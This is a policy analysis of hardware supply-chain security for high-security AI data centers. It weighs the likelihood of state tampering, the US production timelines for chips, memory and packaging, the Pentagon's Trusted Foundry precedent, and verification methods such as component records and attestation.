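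It is still unclear whether isolation and inspection can replace trust in the supplier. Thiergart relies on them to make up for much of what developers can't replace in time, while a former intelligence official cited by Harris and Harris thinks that only controlling the whole supply chain is certain to work. The answer may depend on the component. A developer might be able to contain a suspect power supply or network switch but not a suspect accelerator that handles the model weights.

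## How likely an attack through the hardware supply chain is

A state that wants to steal or sabotage an AI model could tamper with the hardware that runs it, but bribing an employee, stealing a password or exploiting a bug would usually be quicker. Strict supplier rules are worth their cost only if a state would tamper with hardware instead, either today or once developers have blocked these other methods.

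The most detailed public estimates are the feasibility scores in RAND's 2024 study, which are estimates of whether an attack would work, not of how often anyone carries it out.

### RAND's feasibility scores

RAND's scale runs from 1 (up to a 20% chance that a single operation succeeds) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The first three rows of the table are RAND's supply-chain attacks, and the rest are a selection of its other attacks for comparison.

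| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the organization uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code built into its software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to its information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Deliberate backdoors in access-control products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exposed passwords and keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Previously unknown software flaws | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
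| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to isolated networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An OC5 attacker gets the top score for equipment, but also for passwords, software flaws and bribery, so the scores can't show which route the attacker would pick.

RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if many steps remain, so a score of 5 does not mean that the thief would obtain them. The scores also assume that the target has only SL1 security. They further assume that the attacker needs this route, because the experts judged whether an attacker would go ahead "when necessary to steal model weights".

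The category for services and equipment includes both hardware and software. A narrower category, deliberate backdoors in access-control products, scores only 2 for OC5, although RAND describes the two kinds of attack as similar. This rough comparison suggests that much of the high score for equipment comes from the number of things an attacker could choose to compromise. A separate score for altered accelerators might have been much lower.

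The experts' views on supply-chain attacks varied widely. Across all attack routes, they agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers, so the scores are least certain for the attackers that trusted hardware is meant to stop. RAND disregarded claims that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attackers who had already carried it out. This was sensible, but the supply-chain category is so broad that a known software attack could have led RAND to disregard an expert's doubts about the feasibility of hardware attacks.

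### Documented state operations

RAND lists ten real-world examples for services and equipment, five of which concern software or online services. The best known is the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers used a software supplier to reach government departments, including the Pentagon, and companies such as Microsoft and Intel. It shows that a state can get into well-defended organizations through a supplier, but not that it can do so with a chip.

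The other five involve equipment in some way. Two are allegations against China, one is a set of firmware flaws, and one is the Target breach through a cooling system. The fifth, Crypto AG, is the only documented state operation on the list that went through a hardware maker. The CIA and German intelligence owned the company, so they didn't have to get anything into a factory secretly.

American agencies have also intercepted equipment on its way to customers. Bloomberg's 2018 article on hardware implants, reprinted by The Indian Express as *The big hack*, says that US spy agencies favor this method, according to documents leaked by former National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden. RAND cites a press report that US agencies had plans in 2011 to place millions of implants, but that figure includes digital as well as physical implants.

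The closest thing to a known case in AI servers also involves the United States. Money.bg's *"Биг Брадър" от САЩ*, a Bulgarian summary of a 2025 Reuters report, says that US authorities secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips to catch people smuggling them to China. In one 2024 case, trackers were hidden inside the servers as well as in the packaging. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and a tracker is much simpler than an implant that steals weights. But if the report is right, a state has already hidden devices inside AI servers before delivery.

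These cases show that a capable intelligence service can tamper with hardware and sometimes thinks it worthwhile. China makes much of the world's electronics, so it would have more opportunities to tamper with them in the factory, but the cases aren't evidence that it has done so to American data centers.

### Firmware weaknesses

There is good evidence that server firmware is vulnerable, but this is different from evidence of tampering. RAND cites firmware flaws, revealed after a breach of the hardware maker Gigabyte, that put millions of servers at risk. An attacker could exploit such flaws after installation, without access to the factory.

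Chris Day, a security executive at the data center company Cyxtera, said in comments published by Information Security Buzz (2018) that attackers could exploit server management controllers "with or without a backdoor implant". His company had demonstrated an attack that ran code on them remotely.

Attackers do exploit flaws in firmware. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has added one, CVE-2024-54085, to its list of flaws known to have been exploited, and Cyber Security News cites the listing as a reason to pay more attention to firmware in AI data centers. A rule about a supplier's nationality wouldn't prevent this kind of attack, since an honest American company can also write firmware with security flaws.

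The security company NCC Group has shown that a physical implant could work as well. It built tools for an attack that uses a small device placed between a server's management controller and the memory that stores its firmware. The attack works even if the server checks its software at startup. NCC Group notes that suitable chips can be as small as 1.5 millimeters, so one could fit almost anywhere on a board. An attacker would still have to get the device onto the right boards.

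### The disputed Supermicro reports

Bloomberg made the most famous claim about an actual implant in a 2018 article, which reported that testers examining servers for Amazon in 2015 found a chip about the size of a grain of rice that wasn't part of the original design. Supermicro, a California company, had assembled the servers. According to The Indian Express' reprint of the article, investigators concluded that Chinese spies had added the chips at subcontractors' factories in China, and that the attack had reached almost 30 US companies.

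The Verge (2018) reported that Apple, Amazon and Supermicro disputed the claims. An outside company later audited Supermicro's hardware and found nothing malicious, according to ITPro's *Supermicro finds no evidence of China spy chip infiltration*. Supermicro also said that no customer or government agency had ever told it of malicious hardware in its products. Such an audit could miss a few altered boards sent to particular customers, but would be more likely to detect a large operation.

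Two later claims were consistent with Bloomberg's. Yossi Appleboum of the security firm Sepio said his team had found an implant in a client's Supermicro server, but according to DV Hardware, the team couldn't analyze the chip further after the client removed the server. Bloomberg later published a follow-up, which Schneier quotes in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*. In it, a named source, Quinn, said Air Force officials had briefed him about chips hidden in the layers of Supermicro motherboards, so his account was secondhand.

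Nobody appears to have published an independent examination of any of these chips. The companies had commercial reasons to deny the story, but if dozens of organizations had received altered servers, at least one would probably have produced physical evidence by now. The claims could still be partly true, but they are too weakly supported to count as an established case, and RAND describes the Chinese attacks on servers only as alleged.

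Broader claims about AI data centers are even harder to assess. Harris and Harris write that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed" in Chinese-made transformers. The Daily Beast quotes a July 2025 statement by Anthropic that Chinese products in the AI supply chain have "periodically" contained backdoors. Neither statement identifies a product or incident in an AI server that outsiders could check.

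Some policymakers want to act before an attack is confirmed. In September 2026, US lawmakers introduced a bill to keep Chinese-made optical transceivers, which send data through a data center's fiber-optic cables, out of sensitive government systems, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out* (2026). In *The Hidden Supply-Chain Risk Inside America's AI Data Centers*, Swarztrauber supports restrictions because of what an attacker could do with transceivers, given that Chinese companies supply about two-thirds of the world's total and that the firmware can be updated after installation.

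### Why so few cases are public

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a hostile state planting an implant in an AI server, though a limited search of news and web sources could have missed one. Recent criminal cases involving AI servers concern smuggling. In October 2026, for example, Malaysian customs found 30 servers falsely declared as ordinary electronics, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

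The risk may be larger than it seems, because few buyers look inside their chips and state operations can stay hidden for a long time. RAND says that most advanced state-backed intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. It gives the example of a backdoor in the export version of TETRA, a radio encryption standard used by police. The backdoor existed from 1995 but became public only in 2023. Many of the largest AI data centers are only a few years old, so an implant installed with their first servers could easily still be undetected.

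The absence of public cases is decent evidence against widespread tampering, but weak evidence against a few careful operations on important targets. If, for illustration, each hardware operation had a 5% chance of becoming public and states had carried out ten, there would be about a 60% chance that none had come to light. If they had carried out a hundred, that chance would be less than 1%.

The opposite argument is that hardware attacks are common but kept secret. Many of RAND's national security experts said that most top-level state attacks stay secret, which gives this argument some support. Companies may also keep quiet. IAPS notes that most AI companies don't have to report security incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023.

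But there would also be no public cases if there had been no attacks. States keep their software attacks secret too, yet many of those have become public. Either hardware attacks are much harder to detect or states carry out fewer of them, and both are probably true. The experts' testimony doesn't settle this, because RAND reports it for state attacks in general and doesn't say how many involved hardware.

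IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, calls hardware supply-chain attacks a "neglected" technique. The word refers to how little attention defenders give these attacks and is not evidence that attackers use them often.

### The cost of easier routes

For most attackers, other routes are much easier than the hardware supply chain. In 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in an Nvidia software tool that could give an attacker full control of the machine running it. According to the security vendor Eclypsium, the attack needed only a three-line file. An attacker who found such a flaw before researchers did could use it within days.

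An insider can also steal a lot of information without special equipment. US prosecutors accused a former Google engineer of uploading more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure to his personal cloud account, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. He pleaded not guilty. The alleged uploads went on for a year, and Google detected unauthorized uploads only months later. A state that mainly wants research ideas may prefer to recruit an insider, since RAND considers such ideas harder to protect than model weights.

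An implant takes far more work, because the attacker needs a detailed understanding of the product, access to the factory or shipment, and a way to make sure the altered part reaches the right building. Bloomberg's article says that spy agencies are willing to spend millions of dollars and many years on the lasting access an implant can provide. An OC5 attacker could easily afford the money, but would have little reason to spend the time if a stolen password would be enough. AI servers make delivery easier, because a few large companies buy so many of them that a randomly altered server has a good chance of ending up at a site the attacker wants to reach.

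The risk of getting caught might also deter an attacker. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors in AI models, describes states as the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems but says they risk diplomatic damage and retaliation if they are identified. Evidence in hardware may stay in the victim's building for years, and the attacker can't delete it remotely. Its discovery could also hurt the exports of every manufacturer in the attacker's country.

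A saboteur also has quicker options, such as the cheap physical attack that Harris and Harris describe. In open conflict, a state may not try to hide its attack. Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, according to Swarztrauber. An implant is more useful to a state that wants to slow a rival's AI program without starting a war, especially if the failures look like ordinary faults.

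### What happens when developers close the easier routes

Thiergart placed most leading laboratories near SL2 or SL3 in 2025. If they are still there, a state can break in more easily by other means than through hardware. Better passwords, faster software updates and tighter limits on staff access would then probably prevent more attacks on them than replacing a chip supplier.

Attacking through the hardware supply chain becomes more attractive as a developer approaches SL5. If few people can reach the weights, the network is isolated and the software is simple, an attacker has fewer easy alternatives. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly treats hardware backdoors as not necessarily a concern in most security situations but highly relevant to a data center that rival states would both have to trust, because OC5 attackers would be interested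 in it.

Even then, the history of attacks on isolated networks suggests that an attacker might try portable devices and vendors before the chip factory. RAND cites research by the security company ESET that identified 17 sets of malicious software built to reach isolated networks over 15 years. All of them used USB devices, and ESET suspected state involvement in each. RAND also cites a report that the attackers behind Stuxnet, the operation against Iran's nuclear program, hacked five vendors and set up front companies to get one mechanic with a USB device into the Natanz facility. A high-security data center would therefore benefit from controlling peripherals and repair staff before spending heavily on replacing accelerators.

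Leaving hardware security until last is a problem because an attacker has to tamper with equipment before the developer installs it. An intelligence service that expects American laboratories to have much better security by 2029 has a reason to start now, while it can still get at the equipment they are ordering. Accelerators may be obsolete within a few years, but electrical transformers and cooling systems can stay in a building much longer, so an implant in one of those could still be there after the developer has closed the easier routes of attack.

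## Whether trusted hardware can be had in the quantity and time AI developers need

A developer that wants to reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029 needs trusted hardware for the racks it installs in those years. Factories that open later can supply hardware only for replacements and expansions. Whether enough trusted hardware will exist in time depends on the size of the site and on how the buyer defines "trusted".

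### Parts for a large site and a small one

A data center with 1 gigawatt of computing load, which is the power its computers use, excluding cooling, would hold about 514,000 accelerators in about 7,140 racks. This assumes that each rack holds 72 accelerators and draws 140 kilowatts. The power figure is roughly right for racks of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, and newer racks tend to draw more. A 10-megawatt site that only runs finished models, perhaps one of the pilot sites Nevo proposed, would hold about 5,100 accelerators in 71 racks.

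The rest of the estimate takes more guesswork. Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers, and the number of good chips per wafer depends on chip size and the defect rate. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) contains about a dozen memory chips. Every fiber link needs an optical transceiver at each end, so an accelerator whose traffic crosses two layers of switches accounts for about four transceivers.

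| Part | 1-gigawatt site | 10-megawatt site | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks to assemble | 7,140 | 71 | 140 kilowatts per rack |
| Accelerators | 514,000 | 5,100 | 72 per rack |
| Wafers of processor chips | 25,700 | 260 | Enough chips for 20 accelerators per wafer |
| HBM stacks | 4.1 million | 41,000 | Eight per accelerator |
| Wafers of memory chips | 165,000 | 1,600 | 25 finished stacks per wafer |
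| Network adapters | 514,000 | 5,100 | One per accelerator |
| Optical transceivers | 2.1 million | 20,000 | Four per accelerator |

These numbers could easily be off by a third. If each rack drew 200 kilowatts, the large site would have only 5,000 racks and 360,000 accelerators. Storage and network switches outside the racks would use some of the power and lower the count further, while spare parts would raise it. But the large site would still need about 100 times as much of everything as the small one.

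The Defense Science Board (2017), which advises the Pentagon, reported on the supply chain for military electronics. It says a leading-edge chip factory has to start at least 500 wafers a day, because engineers use data from the wafers to keep the process stable. At that rate, a factory could start all the processor wafers for the small site in about half a day and those for the large site in 51 days.

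### Processor chips from Arizona

American production of processor chips is further along than production of memory or packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, bought land in Arizona in 2020. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first factory there is increasing its output and contributing to profits. In July, a Taiwanese newspaper reported that the factory had made some of the first GB300 chips, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026).

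The best clue to the factory's output is that it supplies Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If a wafer yields about 500 phone-sized chips, Apple's share comes to 200,000 wafers a year, nearly eight times what the 1-gigawatt site needs. This is a crude estimate, and Apple would need fewer wafers if many of its chips are smaller. Still, Arizona could probably make the processor chips for one very large AI site if TSMC were willing to put that order ahead of others. Its other Arizona customers include Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm, according to Newsday's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026).

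More capacity should arrive before the SL5 target. TSMC has finished building its second Arizona factory and plans to start volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Chen reported in July that TSMC would start moving equipment into the second factory in the fourth quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. If the third factory takes as long as the second to reach volume production once equipment starts moving in, it would do so around the middle of 2028. Its first accelerators would then ship in late 2028, based on Epoch AI's estimate that accelerators ship 16 weeks after their processor chips are finished.

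A developer that insisted on American-made chips might have to accept older ones. The first Arizona factory uses TSMC's 4-nanometer process (smaller numbers indicate newer generations). TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometer chips in Taiwan in late 2025, and Saleem reports that it plans to bring that process to Arizona by 2028. Until then, rivals without such a rule could buy faster or more efficient accelerators. This would matter more to a laboratory competing to train the next model than to a small site running one finished model.

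Texas is a less certain prospect. TSMC has sent teams there to look at possible sites, and Elon Musk's proposed Terafab project aims for volume chip production in the second half of 2028. Observer reports that Musk acknowledged considerable uncertainty about the schedule, and that he and TSMC disagree about who would operate a shared factory. Neither a TSMC factory in Texas nor Terafab is certain enough for a developer to rely on when planning for 2028 or 2029.

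### Packaging, memory and assembly

Chips made in Arizona for Nvidia's accelerators still have to be flown to Taiwan, where TSMC joins them to their memory in a process called advanced packaging. Buying Arizona chips would therefore not remove the risk of tampering in Taiwan.

TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona, but TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* reports that the company has given no construction timeline and will build at a pace that depends on demand. Packaging is already one of the tightest limits on accelerator production. TSMC still struggles to meet demand despite greatly expanding its packaging capacity every year, according to a summary of its October earnings call by the Taiwanese news site NOWnews (2026).

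Intel offers an alternative to TSMC's packaging method and is preparing to expand production for customers' 2027 products, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. An American company could then do the packaging, and the small site's 5,100 accelerators would be a tiny order. But a chip designer would probably have to adapt an accelerator built for TSMC's method, and Intel would have to package the chips in the United States to satisfy a rule about location.

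Memory is the harder problem. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix breaks ground on the first HBM plant in the US* describes the Korean company's new Indiana site as the first HBM plant in the United States, which implies that the US makes no HBM today. At the groundbreaking on August 27, 2026, SK Hynix said it would open the plant's cleanroom, the dust-free area where chips are processed, in the second half of 2028 and start volume production in the third quarter of 2029. Chief executive Kwak Noh-Jung said he expected the current memory shortage to last through the end of 2030, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026).

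Even then, SK Hynix will produce the memory wafers in South Korea and ship them to Indiana for packaging and testing, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix starts work on US$4 billion Indiana AI memory hub*. Saleem writes that TSMC only needs to bring packaging to the United States to make AI chips entirely there, but this leaves out the memory inside every accelerator package.

Kwak expects the Indiana plant to eventually handle hundreds of thousands of wafers a year. If it handled 200,000, the 1-gigawatt site would need more than 80% of a year's output and would have to compete for it with customers such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. The 10-megawatt site would need about three days' output. The plant could therefore supply several small high-security sites soon after it opens, but it would need years to supply several large ones.

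Server assembly looks easier. Saleem reports that Foxconn has built a plant for GB300 servers in Houston and that Wistron has set up an assembly line in Dallas, but gives no production volumes. If one of these plants finished 20 racks a day for a single customer, it would complete the small site's order in four days and the large site's in just under a year, so the large site's developer would probably want to use both.

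| Stage | US production in late 2026 | Next planned step | Work still done abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chips | One TSMC factory in Arizona, still increasing output | Volume production at the second factory in the third quarter of 2027 | Chips from TSMC's newest process |
| Advanced packaging | None for the GB300 chips made in Arizona, as of July | Two TSMC plants, undated | Packaging of those chips, in Taiwan |
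| HBM | None | Volume production in Indiana in the third quarter of 2029 | All of it now; the wafers even after 2029 |
| Server assembly | Plants in Houston and Dallas | No published expansion date found | Manufacture of many of the parts |

### US-made, allied-made or vetted

If "trusted" means made in the United States, neither site could open with a full set of trusted accelerators before late 2029. Even the small site needs 41,000 stacks of memory, and American plants now produce none. If the rule also covered the memory wafers, the Indiana plant wouldn't satisfy it. Micron, an American company, could change this by making HBM entirely in the United States. If the buyer required American ownership rather than American manufacturing, it could use Micron's memory wherever the company made it.

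An inference site could also use accelerators that don't need HBM. These keep a model's weights in memory on the processor itself or in more ordinary memory chips. A buyer might need more of them to run the same model, and would still have to check where their memory came from. But for a few racks running an important model, this may be better than waiting three years.

An "allied-made" requirement is much easier to meet. South Korea is a US ally, and the rule would presumably also admit Taiwan, which has no defense treaty with the United States but makes most AI chips. The main parts of an accelerator already come from these places. If the rule excluded Taiwan, even processor chips made in Arizona would fail it, because they are packaged in Taiwan.

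For the small site, a rule requiring allied-made parts would mostly affect the cheaper ones. China makes many of the world's circuit boards, basic electronic components and power supplies, and a buyer would have to find other sources for each. The site would also need 20,000 transceivers from non-Chinese companies, which seems manageable even though those companies supply only about a third of the world market.

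The large site's 2.1 million transceivers would be harder to find, especially if other developers had to follow the same rule. The site would also need 4.1 million stacks of memory during a shortage. Developers do obtain such quantities, so requiring allied-made hardware wouldn't make the site impossible, but it would further limit a buyer who already has few options.

If "trusted" only means vetted, every existing plant could qualify, and the rule wouldn't reduce supply unless a supplier failed or refused the checks. That risk is significant because there are so few suppliers. SK Hynix had 58% of the HBM market by revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Samsung and Micron had 21% each, according to figures that The Korea Times attributes to Counterpoint Research. A buyer who rejected SK Hynix would have to get all its HBM from Samsung and Micron, which together had less than half the market.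 Rejecting TSMC would be harder still, since the company told investors in October that all AI customers were working with it.

Suppliers in a shortage also have little reason to accept intrusive inspections. A developer ordering half a million accelerators might persuade TSMC or SK Hynix to screen staff and open their records, but the owner of a 10-megawatt site probably couldn't, even though the smaller order would be easy to fill. That owner might do better to buy through the government or share a vetted batch with a larger customer.

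Vetting can also raise doubts about a supplier that buyers can't easily replace. In December 2026, members of Congress from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips smuggled to China and about a personal relationship that had raised national security concerns, according to Newsday. A strict reviewer might want to resolve these concerns before putting Nvidia on a list of trusted providers, even though they are not evidence that anyone altered its hardware. Most developers couldn't fill a large site in 2028 without Nvidia.

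### The Pentagon's Trusted Foundry program

The Pentagon has faced a similar problem for decades. Its research money helped create the modern chip industry in the 1970s and 1980s. By the 1990s, leading-edge factories had become so expensive that only companies with large commercial sales could afford them, but the military still needed some chips of its own design.

Its answer was the Trusted Foundry program, under which a commercial factory makes military chips alongside its ordinary products. The program aims to protect the integrity and secrecy of chips from design to packaging and testing, according to *Clear Demand Signal Needed for CHIPS Success*, a National Defense Industrial Association paper by Fritze, DiMase and Will (2025). Trusted sources keep a record of custody and limit access, so that outsiders can't alter the chips or copy their designs.

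The Defense Science Board concluded that the Pentagon couldn't afford to own a leading-edge foundry. A factory for the newer generations of chips cost $3 billion to $5 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run. The Pentagon bought less than 1% of the world's application-specific chips (those designed for one purpose).

A small buyer's own factory is wasteful because it must start 500 wafers a day, or 182,500 a year. With annual running costs of $1 billion, each wafer would cost about $5,500. If the Pentagon needed only 1% of those wafers and had no customers for the rest, each wafer it used would cost about $550,000. It pays much closer to the ordinary price by sharing a commercial factory.

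The Defense Science Board recommended that the Pentagon work with a leading-edge commercial foundry and develop ways of using it that do "not rely exclusively on trust". One idea was split fabrication, in which one factory makes the transistors and a second, more trusted factory, which costs much less to equip, adds the wiring that connects them. People at the first factory can't easily tell what each transistor is for, so they don't know what to alter.

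The Indiana memory plant will be a little like this, because it will finish work begun at a factory in Korea. Moving the packaging to Indiana reduces the chance of tampering during packaging and testing. But the Korean factory will make complete memory chips, so its engineers will still know what every circuit does.

In 2017, the Defense Science Board was also less worried about foundries than many people who now write about AI security. It thought leading-edge chips were so hard to make that even a sophisticated adversary was unlikely to alter them during production, and that the risk might be acceptable even in foreign factories. It worried more about stolen designs and about someone altering or swapping a chip later. If that judgment still holds, a developer has a fairly good reason to accept processor chips from Taiwan and focus on securing packaging, shipping and repairs.

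The Defense Science Board pointed out that even a trusted foundry may receive a design that has already been altered, or altered masks for printing the design onto wafers. An AI developer that paid extra for chips made in Arizona would still need to check the designer's tools and files.

### Where the precedent fails

AI companies buy chips in large quantities. TSMC's revenue reached $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Observer attributes much of the growth to AI. The Pentagon didn't need enough chips to keep one factory busy, but a single 1-gigawatt AI site would use more than seven weeks of the minimum factory output that the Defense Science Board described. A group of AI developers could probably keep a dedicated factory busy.

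That removes the Pentagon's main objection to owning a foundry, but the capital cost remains. A factory for 2-nanometer chips costs $25 billion to $35 billion to build and equip, according to TechSpot, at least five times the Defense Science Board's range. The largest AI companies might be able to raise that much together. They would still need an experienced operator, and TSMC insists on running any factory it takes part in.

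The military's chip needs also differ from an AI developer's. A weapons system may keep the same electronics for decades, so the Pentagon needs small numbers of many designs, including some that manufacturers have stopped making. An AI developer needs huge numbers of a few designs and replaces them within several years. A small production line for old chips wouldn't meet that need, but the developer can switch to a more secure design much sooner than the military can replace the electronics in a weapon.

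The Pentagon precedent fits the 10-megawatt site well, because the site's 260 processor wafers are also a small order and its owner could share a factory that already makes the same accelerator for other customers. This would be simpler than making special military chips, because the foundry could use the ordinary design and add only screened staff, sealed shipments and a record of custody. The government would have to open the Trusted Foundry program to private projects or set up something similar.

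### From trusted factories to measured assurance

After the Defense Science Board's report, Congress and the Pentagon put more weight on evidence about the chips themselves. Under section 224 of the 2020 defense authorization act, the microelectronics the Pentagon buys must meet standards for trusted supply chains and operational security. Section 5949 of the 2023 act prohibits certain semiconductor products and has provisions on tracing and assuring supply. The Pentagon also worked on Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance, an approach that would measure how much confidence a buyer can have in a chip instead of declaring its factory trusted.

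This approach would suit AI developers, because a chip from Taiwan or Korea could qualify with enough evidence. But Fritze and colleagues wrote in July 2025, more than eight years after the Defense Science Board's report, that there were still no tiered assurance standards for microelectronics. They want the government to advise an industry coalition that would write the standards, with cheaper requirements for ordinary uses and stricter ones for sensitive systems.

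Fritze and colleagues would then make the standards mandatory for defense and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. Defense accounts for only about 1% of the commercial chip market, so they doubt it can sustain secure American factories by itself. Some members of their association would presumably profit from a mandate, but the argument about market size is sound. They don't name high-security AI data centers as an example, but a few large ones would add a great deal of demand.

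Some narrower standards are ready to use. IPC-1791, an industry standard first released in 2018, covers trusted companies that design, make and assemble circuit boards and cables, and its publisher offers certification. A developer could require it now for these parts, which usually get less attention than accelerators. A related standard for authenticating individual components was still in development in 2025.

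If the government took another eight years to write an assurance standard for accelerators, the standard would come far too late for the SL5 Task Force's target. A developer planning a site for 2029 will probably have to write its own criteria, perhaps with advice from the intelligence agencies, and accept that a later official standard may differ.

### Lead times and the 2029 target

A developer that wants a finished SL5 site by the end of 2029, and allows six months to inspect, install and test the racks, needs them delivered by July. On Epoch AI's estimates, the foundry must then finish the processor chips by about March, and the packaging company must join them to their memory by early May. A foundry in Arizona can meet the March date, but SK Hynix won't begin volume production in Indiana until the third quarter. A site with American-packaged memory would therefore miss the target by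 at least a few months, even if TSMC or Intel could package the accelerators in the United States.

A developer whose building is ready in January 2028 would wait 18 to 21 months for the first volume production of memory in Indiana, and about two more months for packaging and delivery. Few developers would leave a 1-gigawatt site empty for that long. Most would be more likely to install Korean memory and ask for an exemption.

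Companies can't bring these dates forward much by spending more. SK Hynix expects to take about three years from groundbreaking to volume production. The US government finalized its support for the project in December 2024, 20 months before work began. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about five years of construction to reach its present stage. If a government announced a rule in 2027 requiring US-made hardware and paid for new plants immediately, those plants might not produce any before 2030.

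A developer that only wants vetted hardware has the shortest wait for factories, but not for the security features in the draft Security Level 5 standard. It should start talking to chip designers now if it wants those features in 2029.

There seems to be no published estimate of how much a trusted-supply rule would add to the cost of an AI data center. Fritze and colleagues say that American chips cost more than less secure equivalents but don't give a figure. TSMC expects its overseas factories to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points in later years, according to NOWnews. Those figures are averages over everything TSMC sells, so the premium for a chip made in Arizona must be larger.

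Even a large premium on processor chips might not matter much. If a wafer costs $20,000 and American production doubled the price, the 1-gigawatt site would pay about $510 million more for its 25,700 wafers. Nevo expects a full-scale SL5 data center to cost tens of billions of dollars, so this would add less than 3% to a $20 billion site. Memory, boards and inspections would also cost more, but a two-year wait would probably hurt a company racing to build advanced AI far more than the higher prices would.

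The US government has already awarded TSMC $6.6 billion toward its Arizona factories, and SK Hynix $458 million in grants and up to $500 million in loans toward a plant that will cost more than $4 billion. Packaging plants are much cheaper than leading-edge chip factories, and Arizona's accelerator chips are now sent back across the Pacific for packaging. A government that wanted more trusted hardware by 2029 would probably get the most for its money by funding packaging plants.

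## Whether isolation and inspection can replace trusted suppliers

A developer that opens an SL5 site in 2028 or 2029 will almost certainly have to install some hardware from suppliers it can't fully trust. It can still check the parts against factory records, verify each device's identity, take samples apart, and cut the site off from outside networks. These measures can do a lot to prevent theft of model weights but much less to prevent sabotage.

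### Component records

CISA has published a framework for hardware bills of materials, which list a product's components and their makers. It provides standard names for component attributes, a common format, and advice on which details a buyer needs for which purpose. If someone discovers a compromised memory chip, an operator with good lists can find every server that contains the same part. The operator can also use the lists to enforce a ban on a supplier several steps back in the supply chain. But a list contains only what the vendor put in it, and even an accurate list can't show whether a manufacturer altered its own part.

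Companies haven't yet agreed on what these records should contain. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi) describes a January 2026 workshop with companies including Google, Microsoft, Intel and Micron. Participants thought the problem was too big for any one company, but they were reluctant to reveal proprietary data or give up their own tracking systems, and they did not agree on who should pay. Cloud companies and chipmakers set a short-term goal of agreeing on a minimum set of data. The government group listed further work on hardware bills of materials as a goal for 2028–2029, the same years as the SL5 Task Force's target. A developer ordering racks for those years will probably have to negotiate its own records with each vendor.

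NIST has tested a way to check that a delivered machine matches its records. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, NIST's guide SP 1800-34, describe the process:

1. After assembly, the manufacturer records the machine's parts, signs the record, and ties it to a secret key stored in the machine.
2. On delivery, the buyer checks the signature and confirms that the record belongs to that machine, which stops a counterfeiter from shipping a copied record with a different one.
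3. Software scans the machine and compares the parts it finds with the record.
4. The buyer repeats the scan while the machine is in use, to catch later swaps.

Dell's version for servers needs no network connection, so it would work inside an isolated site. In the tests, Diamond and colleagues gave the software another machine's record, and separately changed a virtual machine's simulated hardware. Verification failed both times, as it should have. But they didn't run a red-team exercise, in which specialists try to defeat the system, and they tested laptops, servers and hard drives rather than AI accelerators.

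The scan can find only parts that report an identifier. A memory module reports a serial number, but an implant hidden under a chip need not report anything. The scan would also miss an altered part that the factory installed before making the record, because the part would match the record. The method is therefore best at catching parts swapped between the factory and the data center.

Repairs complicate this, because every replacement part causes a mismatch until someone updates the record. For Dell's servers, the company's technicians create a new record and Dell signs it. Other systems let the owner issue an addendum, which would suit a site that doesn't admit outside technicians. In a large AI data center, where hardware fails daily, the people who update the records would become attractive targets for bribery.

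In an invented example from Diamond and colleagues, stricter provenance requirements would reduce the impact of counterfeit servers by 20% and raise costs by 20%. Changing the supplier would reduce the impact by 80% and raise costs by 40%. The company does both, so in this example provenance records supplement the choice of a good supplier.

### Attestation and confidential computing

Attestation checks the firmware of a single device. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how it works on Nvidia's H100 accelerator. The manufacturer burns a unique secret key into each chip during production. At startup, the chip checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware before running it. It then combines the secret key with measurements of the firmware to create a second key, which it uses to sign a report.

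The buyer's software checks that a chain of certificates leads back to Nvidia and uses an Nvidia service to check that the certificates are still valid. It then compares the measurements in the report with the values Nvidia published for that firmware. If everything matches, the buyer has good evidence that the device is a genuine H100 running approved firmware. An isolated site would need local copies of the information that the software normally gets from Nvidia online.

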